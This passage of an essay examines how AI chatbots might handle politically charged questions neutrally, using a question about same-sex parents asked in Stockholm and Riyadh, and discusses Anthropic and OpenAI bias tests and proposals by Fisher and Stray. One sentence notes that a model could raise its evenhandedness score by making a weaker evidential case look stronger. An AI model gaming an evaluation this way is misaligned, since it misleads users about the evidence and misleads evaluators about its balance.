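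These tests are little help in judging how models answer questions about same-sex parents in other countries. Anthropic did not assess political debates outside the United States. OpenAI began with American English and wrote that early results elsewhere showed the same kinds of bias, but gave no figures. Anthropic's categories include abortion and OpenAI's topics include parenting, but neither company reported a separate score for family questions. Both varied the slant of the question but not the user's country or religion, so a model could score very well on both tests and still give a conservative Muslim less support than other users.

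Mirrored requests also work better for the moral part of the question than for the factual part. Anthropic's grader checks whether the evidence is equally good on both sides. If one user asks for research showing that two fathers raise children as well as other couples, and another asks for research showing that they don't, an accurate answer to the first will include more evidence. A model could raise its score by making the weaker case look stronger than it is.

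### Getting closer to neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral, because its training text, design and users all introduce some bias, and because people disagree about what neutral means. They also doubt that full neutrality would always be desirable. But they adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so a developer who can't reach full neutrality can still get closer to it.

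They propose eight techniques. Some apply to a single answer, such as refusing, presenting a range of reasonable views, or disclosing the answer's slant. Others apply to a whole system, and one relies on people having a choice of models with different leanings. Each has drawbacks. A choice of models, for example, would protect a user in Lagos only if that user had access to several and knew how they differed.

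If nobody can reach neutrality, developers need a way to measure progress toward it, or the goal could excuse whatever they do. Stray suggests showing an answer to people on each side of a dispute and asking whether it fairly represents their view among others. Among the answers that every side approves of equally, developers would then choose the one with the highest approval. Suppose one answer about gay adoption satisfies 80% of supporters and 20% of opponents, another satisfies 55% of each, and a third satisfies 30% of each. Stray would choose the second.

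Approval is measured as a percentage of each side, so a side's size makes no difference. The few Nigerians who approve of same-sex parents would count as much as the many who don't, and the small minority of Swedes who object would count as much as the majority. This protects minorities better than giving each view space in proportion to its support. But someone still has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray also warns that on the most bitter questions even the best answer might satisfy only a fifth of each side, since people tend to see balanced reports as biased against them. Equal approval is also the wrong test for the factual part of an answer, because both sides can approve of a false statement.

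### One question in Stockholm and Riyadh

Suppose a user in Stockholm and a user in Riyadh each say where they live and ask whether two men can raise a child as well as a mother and father can. The table gives a short answer under each position, using the equal-space version of neutrality.

| Position | Answer in Stockholm | Answer in Riyadh |
|---|---|---|
| Local norms | Yes. Most people here think so, and two men can adopt together. | No. A child should grow up with a married mother and father, as Islam teaches. |
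| Human rights standards | Yes. Being gay makes nobody a worse parent, and treating gay parents as worse is discrimination. | The same answer, adding that no state should punish people for a same-sex relationship. |
| Neutrality | Some people think two men can do it just as well. Others think a child needs a mother and a father. | The same answer. |

Most people in each city would find the local answer familiar, and the authorities there would not see it as foreign interference. But the two users end up with opposite beliefs about how children of same-sex parents fare. The chatbot also tells a gay man in Riyadh, solely because he lives there, that he would make a bad father.

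If the model follows human rights standards, it gives both users the same facts and gives the gay man some support. But it decides a moral question for people who didn't ask it to, and it may lose the Saudi user's trust before it presents the research. This approach also overstates how much legal agreement exists, since Saudi Arabia has never joined the UN covenant on civil and political rights.

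An answer that gives each side equal space offends fewer people, but it teaches them almost nothing because it leaves out the research and the law. It also treats the factual part of the question as a matter of taste.

A fourth answer keeps the facts fixed, states each country's law and attributes the moral views to the people who hold them. Both users would read the same opening:

Most studies find that children of same-sex couples do about as well as other children. Nearly all of this research comes from rich Western countries, so researchers know much less about families elsewhere. Whether a child ought to have a mother and a father is a moral question, and the studies can't settle it.

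The user in Stockholm would then read:

In Sweden, two men can marry and adopt a child together. About three quarters of Swedes say same-sex couples are as good at parenting as other couples, and about a tenth disagree. Many conservative Christians and Muslims believe that a child should have a mother and a father, whatever studies find.

The user in Riyadh would read this instead:

> In Saudi Arabia, two men cannot marry or adopt a child together, and courts can punish sex between men, in principle with death. UN human rights bodies condemn such punishments. The country's religious authorities teach that children belong with a married man and woman. Many people elsewhere, including some Muslims, think two fathers can raise children just as well. If this concerns you personally, you could be at risk if the wrong person sees this conversation.

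With this version, both users learn what researchers have found, and the one who may be in danger gets a warning. The Riyadh text includes no percentage because the World Values Survey figures from 2017 to 2020 don't cover Saudi Arabia.

It also has drawbacks. A supporter of human rights standards will dislike seeing the death penalty reported in the same flat tone as an adoption rule, and attributing the condemnation to UN bodies only partly answers that objection. The gay man in Riyadh learns that researchers and many other people are on his side, but the chatbot doesn't say that it is. A religious conservative may object that putting the research first makes it seem the most important part. Saudi officials may not accept the opening at all, and the company would then have to decide whether to cut it and tell the user it had done so.

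The answer isn't fully neutral either, because someone chose which studies and groups to mention, and in what order. A developer can at least check whether those choices depend on who is asking. If the user in Riyadh had asked whether a mother and father raise a child better than two men, the answer should have opened with exactly the same words.
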